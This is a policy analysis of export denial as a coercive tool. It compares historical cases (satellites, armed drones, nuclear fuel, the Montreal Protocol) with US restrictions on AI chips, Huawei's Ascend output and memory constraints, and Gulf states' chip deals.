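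In his weakest argument, Hoffner takes the fact that hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014 as a sign that they had never mattered much. But the State Department had found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose makers had failed to get licences. According to SpaceNews, Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the product line, gave it up because of the department's attempts to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR. ITAR-free satellites disappeared at least partly because the United States had power over a French company's supply chain, as it now has over the supply chains of most chipmakers.

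The rule probably cost American companies most of their potential sales to China and a modest amount elsewhere. The Space Review's interviews with satellite executives suggested that only three to six contracts outside China had gone to non-American makers to avoid ITAR, so most buyers there seem to have accepted the paperwork.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a 1987 arrangement under which supplier states agree to restrain exports of missiles and large drones. Its strictest rules apply to systems that can travel more than 300 kilometres and carry more than 500 kilograms (DroneXL, *China is a major exporter of armed drones*, 2020). China is not a member. The United States had approved the sale of 103 large drones by 2018, but only Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom had received armed versions (Center for Public Integrity, 2018).

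Several Arab governments that Washington turned down bought Chinese drones instead. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Jordan had asked for American drones several times before it went to Chinese sellers. Iraq bought at least four Chinese Rainbow drones in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for American Predators, and the United Arab Emirates bought two models of the Chinese Wing Loong after its own Predator deal fell through. South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* adds that Iraq used its drones for more than 260 strikes on Islamic State.

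Chinese drones were also much cheaper, and some customers would have bought them anyway. Pakistan accounted for 25 per cent of Chinese drone sales up to the end of 2017, Egypt for 23 per cent and Myanmar for 13 per cent, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures quoted in The Washington Times. Pakistan was already a large buyer of Chinese weapons, and the United States was very unlikely to arm Myanmar under any drone policy. Denial more plausibly explains the purchases by Jordan, Iraq and the Emirates, because they tried to buy American drones first.

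The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power think tank that wanted drones taken out of the regime, warned that these sales could become a lasting strategic advantage for China because drones stay in service for decades and China was offering to involve local industry. So far the sales have led to little else. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025) counts about 18 countries that have bought armed drones from China and names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt as the main buyers. Of those four, only Pakistan is a major importer of Chinese arms in general. The Gulf states hedged by filling one gap in their arsenals with Chinese equipment while otherwise remaining American security partners.

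The United States conceded more than the buyers did. Jack Watling, quoted in RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019), said that the Trump administration had lowered its threshold for drone sales partly because the Emirates had bought from China. In July 2020 the administration also exempted slower drones from the strictest category. American sales still carry conditions, which according to Army Recognition include monitoring of how the buyer uses the drones, a promise not to pass them on, and limits on the weapons they can carry.

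### Nuclear fuel

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the share of the fissile isotope has been raised from the natural 0.7 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. For many years the US government was the only seller of enrichment outside the communist world. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders. Nuclear Engineering International's *Is trade action fair on U?* recounts that American planners expected hundreds of new reactors and thought they would run out of capacity, so the motive does not seem to have been coercion.

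European governments had begun to prepare competing enrichment plants before they were refused anything, and the closure then gave them customers and made their plants easier to justify. West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the treaty behind their enrichment company, Urenco, in March 1970, according to the campaign group WISE. France set up a rival consortium, Eurodif, after the others excluded it from Urenco. Public Citizen, another campaign group, describes both as attempts to escape the American monopoly. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, says that the closure forced foreign governments to develop competing plants, but the dates suggest a weaker effect.

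Many of the expected reactors were never built, and Montange reports that American forecasts of demand were wrong by a factor of about ten. By 1985 the plants available to the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million units of enrichment a year, but customers wanted only about 22 million. American prices were also too high. The Department of Energy, which ran the American plants, promised to charge no more than $135 a unit, while Montange cites an estimate of about $90 for Urenco's costs. Some of the customers who left would have done so even if the United States had kept taking new orders.

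A letter from the Department of Energy (1979) to the US nuclear regulator isolates the effect of uncertainty better than the market figures do. In February 1979 a West German utility cancelled its American enrichment contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor because it worried that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had made the timing of export licences unpredictable. It had no complaint about the department's performance or production schedule. Another contract ended in April, and the department expected to lose two more. In each case the utility was moving to a European supplier. The department had a reason to stress this explanation, because it wanted the regulator to issue five-year licences. Even so, the departing customers had working reactors or firm plans for one.

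West Germany had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975, so it was already doing what the United States wanted. The 1978 act targeted countries that weren't, by making American nuclear exports conditional on full safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a country's nuclear sites, not only those with imported equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, adopted the same condition in 1992.

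South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all agreed to full safeguards at about this time, but they did so before the Suppliers Group adopted its condition. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on full safeguards that December, and joined the treaty in 1995 and 1998 respectively. At most, the three were responding to earlier American demands or to Germany, which supplied reactors to Argentina and Brazil and had announced a similar condition in 1990. They also had other reasons. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in Argentina and Brazil, and South Africa was dismantling apartheid and trying to end its isolation.

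India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors after the United States stopped, and China built reactors for Pakistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Apparently, a country with a large market and a patient government could wait until suppliers lifted their restrictions.

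### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and electronics factories. UNEP's *Article 4*, which covers trade with non-members, required members to stop importing the main chemicals from them in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them in January 1993. It also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state could avoid these bans without joining the treaty if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits.

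South Korea is probably the best example of how the bans worked. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korean factories made 36 per cent of the chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, and Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Refusing to sell it the chemicals would not have hurt it for long. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals, even if the product contained none. Korea joined in 1992. A year later the members decided such a ban was impractical, because inspectors could hardly tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board.

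The threat that seems to have mattered most to Korea was therefore never carried out. It was also a threat to Korea's exports, not its supplies. That makes it a poor parallel for withholding chips, because a country that cannot get Nvidia's chips can still sell its goods abroad.

The trade bans were not enough to bring most poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol, even with an extra ten years to comply. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the members met in London and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay the added costs. India and China had made money a condition of joining. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and its donors set aside another $80 million for India and China to join. Membership reached 163 by 1997 and now stands at 198 (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working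 Group*). The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

The OECD considers the effects of the money and the bans impossible to separate, and suggests that they worked in sequence. The fund brought in India and China, and once they were members, so little of the world market remained outside that almost everyone else had to join. The rise in membership after 1990 may exaggerate the effect of both, because some states would have signed eventually without being paid or threatened. Substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted, which made joining easier every year. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) reflects this by assuming that the net benefit of membership grows over time.

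### How the cases compare

The table splits the nuclear case in two, because the closure of 1974 offered customers no way to comply and the later conditions did.

| Case | Was there a rival supplier? | Could outsiders comply and be supplied? | Were they paid? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Not at first; Russia's system was a weak alternative | GPS was open to all, with no guarantee for the future | No | Europe and China built their own and kept using GPS |
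| Commercial satellites, 1999–2014 | Yes, in Europe | China could not; others could, with delays | No | A European product for China; most other buyers stayed |
| Armed drones | Yes, China | Rarely | No | Arab states bought Chinese drones and stayed US partners |
| Nuclear fuel, 1974 closure | Just starting, in Europe | No | No | European plants grew and took American customers |
| Nuclear supply conditions, from 1978 | Yes, for some holdouts | Yes | Not directly | Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted; India, Pakistan and Israel did not |
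| Ozone treaty | Yes; some outsiders could make their own | Yes | Yes | Nearly every state joined |

Outsiders accepted a treaty or full safeguards only in the last two cases, where complying gave them access to supply. In the 1974 closure and most of the drone refusals, customers were offered no terms to accept, so they went elsewhere. This fits the participation condition, under which a state complies only if doing so leaves it better off than refusing. Rival suppliers seem to matter less than one might expect, since outsiders joined in the ozone case even though rivals existed.

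Six cases are too few to tell which feature made the difference. The ozone treaty offered money, unlike the others, but that was not the only difference. Its members were also giving up the chemicals themselves, so a state that stayed out was investing in an industry that would soon have few customers. The suppliers of AI chips are instead buying as many as they can, so a state that refuses their terms is holding on to a technology with a growing market.

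### Threats that nobody had to carry out

A comparison like this one may also be biased. Suppose a supplier threatens to cut off 100 states unless they accept some condition. Seventy need the supply badly and give in at once, so they keep it. The supplier cuts off the other thirty, and five of those give in later, so 75 of the 100 states end up accepting the condition. But anyone who studies only the cut-offs will find five successes in thirty cases and conclude that denial works 17 per cent of the time.

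Researchers on economic sanctions call this a selection effect. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede early. The states that end up sanctioned are those that can withstand sanctions or care most about the issue. *Modeling Selection Bias in Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin 2002) models this bias statistically. Publicity adds a further bias, because a French company that advertises its freedom from American rules attracts more attention than an operator that files the paperwork those rules require.

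Several of the five cases include threats that worked without being carried out. Many satellite operators must have given up the idea of a cheap Chinese launch so that they could buy American. In the mid-1970s South Korea cancelled plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its supply of civilian reactors and hinted at consequences for the alliance. Because the United States never cut off that supply, the episode seldom appears in lists of nuclear denials. The ozone treaty's threats are better documented only because they are written into its text. Sollberger and colleagues note that its members did not suspend any party's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trade in one class of chemicals.

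The cases therefore cannot show that denial usually fails, or how often it succeeds. A list of Huawei contracts has the same bias, because it leaves out governments that considered a contract but dropped it to keep their access to Nvidia.

Some of the comparison still holds, because it does not depend on a success rate. The selection effect hides states that gave in to a threat, which they could do only if the supplier offered them a way to give in. European utilities had no such option when the United States closed its order books in 1974, and neither did Jordan when it asked for armed drones, as far as published accounts show. These customers bought from someone else, usually without breaking off relations with the first supplier, which is fair evidence of how states react to a flat refusal.

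Evidence about the order of events within a single case is also fairly reliable, because hidden successes elsewhere would not change it. Few developing countries joined the ozone treaty while it offered only trade bans and extra time, and many joined after it added money. The West German utilities had been satisfied customers, and their government had already accepted the NPT, but they left when licences became unpredictable.

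The test gives a less clear result for the nuclear conditions. India, Pakistan and Israel are the states one would expect to hold out after easier cases had given in, so their refusal is little evidence of how the condition worked on everyone else. But most of the NPT's members joined for reasons that had little to do with fuel, so it would be just as misleading to count them all as successes of denial.

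## Has denial made China able to supply AI chips to others?

In the earlier cases, most customers who left an American supplier had someone else to buy from. Arab governments bought Chinese drones, and West German utilities bought European fuel. A government that cannot get Nvidia chips can turn to China only if Huawei has chips to sell. American restrictions on AI chips help Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of China, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much Huawei can produce.

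### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

The best argument that denial has made China able to supply AI chips is that export controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers at home. For decades the Chinese government urged local firms to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. A firm that could lose access to foreign chips next year has a reason to try a worse domestic chip now, and its orders help the domestic maker improve.

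The figures for chipmaking equipment fit this account. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. It reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip. CSIS also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

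These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. Part of the rise comes from barring foreign companies from selling some machines to China, which increases the Chinese makers' share even if they sell no more machines than before. CSIS itself thinks the equipment gains probably come from factories making older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly don't restrict.

The same analysis allows a rough comparison between restricted and unrestricted products. CSIS finds China's shift away from foreign suppliers easiest to see in older, simpler chips, where Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. If the controls were the main cause, the shift should have been fastest in advanced chips. CSIS explains some of the recent buying as a precaution against future controls, which is plausible for the years after 2022 but not for the eight years before.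 The comparison is only suggestive, because older chips are also much easier to make.

China was already funding and trying to expand its own chip industry before the United States restricted AI chip exports to it. The government has put an estimated $150 billion of public funds into the industry since it launched its semiconductor plan in 2014. It wanted domestic makers to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent. Huawei also had its own AI chip before the restrictions. According to McGuire, TSMC manufactured the first Ascend 910 until 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from working for Huawei.

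The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* attributes another change to the controls. Huawei, Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon are building custom chips instead of copying Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs. Custom chips do fewer kinds of calculation but do them more efficiently. The controls may well have hastened this change, since Chinese firms could not buy the best GPUs. But Google, which faces no such controls, designs custom AI chips too. McGuire estimated that Google's chips for 2025 would have about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's.

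*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers, measures how severe the denial was. It uses the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 to compare those under export control with those outside it. The researchers found a 23.6-fold performance gap, which the decision to allow the H200 would cut to 3.54-fold. They also found that performance at the 16-bit precision common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, a fixed limit on exports becomes about four times as restrictive in three years. The study measures the pressure on Chinese buyers but not how the Chinese industry responded, so it doesn't show how much faster that industry grew as a result.

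On this evidence, the controls probably sped up the development of China's own AI chip industry, mostly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win. The size of the effect is unclear.

### The chips China chose not to buy

China has had two chances to buy American chips since the middle of 2025. If it were building its own only because it could not buy American ones, we would expect it to have bought them then.

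The first was the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet the American limits. The US government banned its sale to China and then allowed it again in the summer of 2025, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Two American analyses doubted that China meant to do without American chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought Beijing would reverse its policy once Huawei ran out of memory chips, or was perhaps holding out for a better chip. McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help.

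If it was a tactic, it worked, because in December 2025 President Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Huawei's published plans did not include a chip that powerful until the end of 2027. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 as well. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

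On paper, an H200 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's earlier H100, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong have roughly two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, by the estimate discussed below. The Chinese government now seems to put self-sufficiency ahead of computing power in the short run. It may still be bargaining, this time for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but that seems less likely because Chinese companies forgo more computing power each month they go without the H200s.

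Chinese companies seem to have different priorities from their government. The leading developers still train largely on Nvidia chips, and several took H200s when they were allowed to. So at least part of Huawei's domestic market now depends on Chinese import policy and would remain even if the United States lifted its controls.

The export controls may still be the reason for Beijing's import policy, since a buyer that has lost its supply once has good reason to distrust an offer to resume it. The H200 episode shows that a current lack of access cannot be the only cause of China's shift to domestic chips. It doesn't show whether Beijing would be turning down such chips if Washington had never restricted them.

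### How many chips can Huawei make?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of H100s that would have the same processing power on paper. For 2026, this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the favourable end of the uncertainty range.

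A shortage of memory is the main reason Huawei cannot make more AI chips. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory dies, and China has only begun to produce it. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
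| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The stockpile exists because the United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left in 2026.

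Half of the year's chips have no HBM, which handicaps them less in the first stage of answering a question than in the second. In the first stage, the model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, it produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at the second.

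Huawei's 950DT has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. Nvidia's B300, a current chip, can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations a second at very low precision, while the 950 series manages two quadrillion. Huawei compares better with Nvidia's H20: Ascend 950 cards produce text 50 to 150 per cent faster, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Next Web. That comparison matters to Chinese companies choosing between the two, but much less in most other countries, where buyers who get a licence can have far better Nvidia chips than the H20.

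Manufacturing adds to Huawei's difficulties. SMIC makes most of its logic dies, which do the calculations, but gets many fewer working ones from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Defects land at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and the share of good dies falls exponentially with their area:

Yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

Each of the two logic dies in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, compared with about 400 for those in a 950. If a wafer had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 14 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 per cent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three and a half times as many working dies from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank them, even though doing so reduced performance somewhat.

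Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three months for similar technology. Huawei must also share SMIC's factories with other Chinese firms. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and needs the same scarce wafers and memory. China's total supply is therefore larger than Huawei's, but one company's expansion can reduce another's output.

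### Is China's shortage growing?

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, argued that China will become shorter of AI chips over time and is unlikely to send any to data centres abroad. Huawei's computing output is rising slowly, because SMIC is stuck with old technology and Huawei's 950 chip has less processing power than the 910C it replaces. Demand is rising much faster. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

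Some of McGuire's figures for 2025 were too low, including the 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that he attributed to SemiAnalysis. Three months earlier, Patel and colleagues had estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 in their SemiAnalysis report, and had said that a reported figure of 200,000 was far from accurate. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and assumed that Huawei had only Chinese HBM. McGuire's "aggressive" scenario of 800,000 chips for 2025 was therefore about right. His conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even in that scenario Huawei would have only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing output in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

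Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic about 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer chips than in 2025 unless it got more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway in half of its chips. Forecasts that rest on a single bottleneck can fail when a company accepts a worse product to get around it.

The strongest estimate on the other side comes from the same report. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make enough logic dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough memory. That would be about four million H100-equivalents, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output, and some of those chips might well go abroad. Chinese negotiators seem to agree that memory is holding Huawei back. In trade talks they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or lithography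 machines.

The main uncertainty is therefore how soon China can make its own HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would support only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. This makes Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT in 2026 one of its less certain ones.

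Its most optimistic calculation is that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output for 2026. By 2030, Huawei might therefore have enough chips left over to supply other states, even without matching Nvidia.

Chinese companies' share of their home market is a poor guide to whether they have chips to spare. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an analysts' forecast, but even a share that high would not show that China could meet its own demand without Nvidia. If Chinese buyers wanted three million chips and could get only 1.5 million, all of them Chinese, the domestic share would be 100 per cent with half the demand unmet.

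Prices are a better guide, and they suggest a shortage. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, says Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. The developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

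So McGuire is probably right that China will remain short of chips for several years. His claim that it will therefore export none is weaker. The Chinese government is leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong for strategic reasons despite the shortage, and it might send a few thousand Ascends abroad for similar reasons.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

Huawei's first known attempts to sell AI chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia went badly. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, the company approached possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It offered a few thousand 910Bs, an older model than the 910C it was selling at home, but had completed no deals. Buyers in the Emirates showed little interest, and the state of the Thai talks was unclear. Patel and colleagues say the American controls led Malaysia to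 distance itself from Huawei's Ascend chips too.

Huawei had a better system to offer foreign customers, the CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 newer chips. But they could only rent time on it in China, because Huawei did not have enough of those chips to export. For a state worried about being cut off, renting offers much less protection than having chips in its own data centre.

It is hard to tell from this episode whether Huawei lacked chips or customers. The approaches came two months after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, when Nvidia was signing large deals in the Gulf. Buyers who expected to get Nvidia's chips had little reason to want a few thousand old Ascend chips. They might have been more interested if Washington had still been refusing them Nvidia's.

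Huawei has become more ambitious abroad since it launched the 950 series in March 2026. In June the head of its Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips there, but he gave no date and said the chips were still at an early stage of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reported plans for a launch in South Korea in the last quarter of the year. Huawei has also been exploring sales in Egypt, and by September Malaysia was considering its chips for a $494 million national AI project, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

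Huawei took the most concrete step on 30 November 2026, when it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service had gone on sale in China only on 30 September. The two-month gap suggests that Huawei wants foreign business even while it cannot meet demand at home. But a cloud service can serve foreign customers using chips that stay in China, so the launch is not evidence that Huawei has hardware to export.

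These plans give little support to the idea that American denial created openings for Huawei. South Korea is a close American ally with good access to Nvidia chips. Huawei was already considering Latin America in June, five months before the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil. A simpler explanation is that Huawei finally had a new product and buyers everywhere were short of computing power. Denial could still affect which of these countries buy from Huawei.

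### What a few thousand chips can do

Small orders would take up little of China's chip output or money. A shipment of 3,000 chips is 0.2 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs $20,000. At that price, the Chinese government could pay for the whole shipment with $60 million, compared with the $150 billion it has spent on its chip industry. Shipments of this size to 20 countries would total 60,000 chips, well under half of what DeepSeek wants for one data centre. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a campaign, with Beijing's backing, to export Chinese AI technology, so the company need not judge each sale by its profit.

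Such an order could also help the buyer. On paper, 3,000 chips of the 950 series have the processing power of about 1,500 H100s. That is too little to train a leading model, but it is about twice the amount that the November 2026 rule treats as "significant". A government could use the chips to run open-weight models for its ministries and keep those services going if it lost its American supply. The 950DT suits this fairly well because producing answers depends more on fast memory, which it has, than on processing power, where it is weak. In the coercion model, a small purchase gives the state a better fallback, which reduces what an American supplier can demand of it.

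Huawei could not supply a state that wants as many AI chips as the Emirates, and both the buyer and American officials know this. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had as much processing power as half of all the AI chips he expected Huawei to make that year. Huawei also could not quickly follow a small order with a large one, because the chips would take about eight months to make and the buyer would be competing for them with Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

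A first order can also lead to later ones, because the customer's engineers learn Huawei's software and the customer's next data centre is easier to build with the same chips. This gives China a reason to subsidise sales now, years before it has a surplus. But the experience could just as well deter the customer from ordering again. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete the training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A ministry in a country with few AI engineers would probably get less help than DeepSeek did, although running a finished model is easier than training one.

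Small Chinese sales abroad may have more influence in Washington than in the countries that receive the chips. The United States loosened its drone rules partly because the Emirates had bought from China. According to McGuire, fear that Huawei was becoming a real competitor also helped persuade the Trump administration to approve the H200 for China, although Huawei had very little to sell abroad at the time. McGuire opposed that decision partly because he thought China could export its Ascend chips if Chinese companies could fill their own data centres with H200s. So far Beijing has prevented this by keeping most of the H200s out.

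## What did the Gulf states do when chips were withheld?

In 2025 Huawei had only a few thousand older chips to offer the Gulf, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted hundreds of thousands. If withholding American chips can win compliance anywhere, it should have done so there. Companies in both countries did give up Huawei equipment, or promise not to buy it, to get American chips. But the United States also loosened its conditions a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so the same case is cited by people who think a rich buyer can wait for the United States to give way.

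### Fighter jets and a phone network

The United States first made this kind of demand over aircraft. In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, the UAE signed an agreement to buy 50 F-35 fighters. Emirati mobile operators had built their 5G networks with Huawei equipment, and the Biden administration feared that China could use it to gather information about the jets. It wanted the UAE to remove the equipment before the jets arrived and to accept limits on how it could use the jets. Around the same time, the administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected of having a military purpose. Leaked intelligence suggested in 2023 that construction was continuing, according to Middle East Eye.

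In December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks, citing the cost and the restrictions on its sovereignty. That month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

The UAE turned down a demand to remove Huawei equipment two years before its leading AI company accepted a similar one. The participation condition explains the difference fairly well. Replacing the equipment in a national phone network is expensive and disruptive, and France was selling a good fighter jet without requiring the UAE to do so. An AI company could replace its Huawei servers much more cheaply, and nobody outside the United States sold large quantities of chips close to Nvidia's best.

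### G42 gives up Huawei

That company was G42, which is backed by the Abu Dhabi government and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee describe close business relationships between G42 and Chinese companies, including Huawei. They also cite reports that American intelligence officials caught G42 passing on US technology that improved China's missiles. If those reports are right, the United States had reason to refuse G42 chips whatever it hoped to get in return.

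The licence requirement for advanced chips applied to the Gulf from November 2023. In December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* presents the removal of Huawei equipment as a condition of that investment.

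The order of events suggests that withholding chips contributed to G42's concession, but it doesn't show how much was due to the licence rule. American officials had been pressing G42 about its Chinese ties for months before the rule took effect. G42 also had reason to want Microsoft's money, cloud business and standing in Washington, even if chips had been freely available. G42 removed Chinese equipment only from its own data centres, and the phone networks that had held up the F-35 sale kept their Huawei equipment.

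The UAE's concessions gained it less than it might have hoped. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in its middle tier, which capped chip imports, along with many countries that had made no concessions.

### The deals of May 2025

The Trump administration announced that it would drop the diffusion rule just before the president toured the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The campus is part of the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 would build the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Gulf Today (2025) expected the first phase to open in 2026 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips.

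Reports differ on the number of chips in the wider deal. During the talks, Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report of more than a million, with a fifth for G42. Middle East Eye later reported that the original agreement covered up to 500,000. Most of the chips were apparently meant for American companies operating in the UAE, which was one way to reassure officials who did not trust G42.

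Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund had just set up. Nvidia announced that Humain would install several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. Humain also agreed a $10 billion deal with AMD and a partnership with Qualcomm (Fortune, 2025). Buying from three American chip designers protects Humain against high prices or delays at one of them, but does little to protect it from the US government, which can refuse licences for all three.

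In return, according to UTS, the Gulf governments promised to build their data centres to American technology standards. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

### Six months without licences

Withdrawing the diffusion rule did not release any chips, because the 2023 licence requirement was still in force. Some American officials tried to keep G42 from getting any chips. Middle East Eye cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department had no plan to approve any for the company. The first large licence after the deal, in October 2025, let Nvidia ship chips to the UAE, where OpenAI was to operate a data centre.

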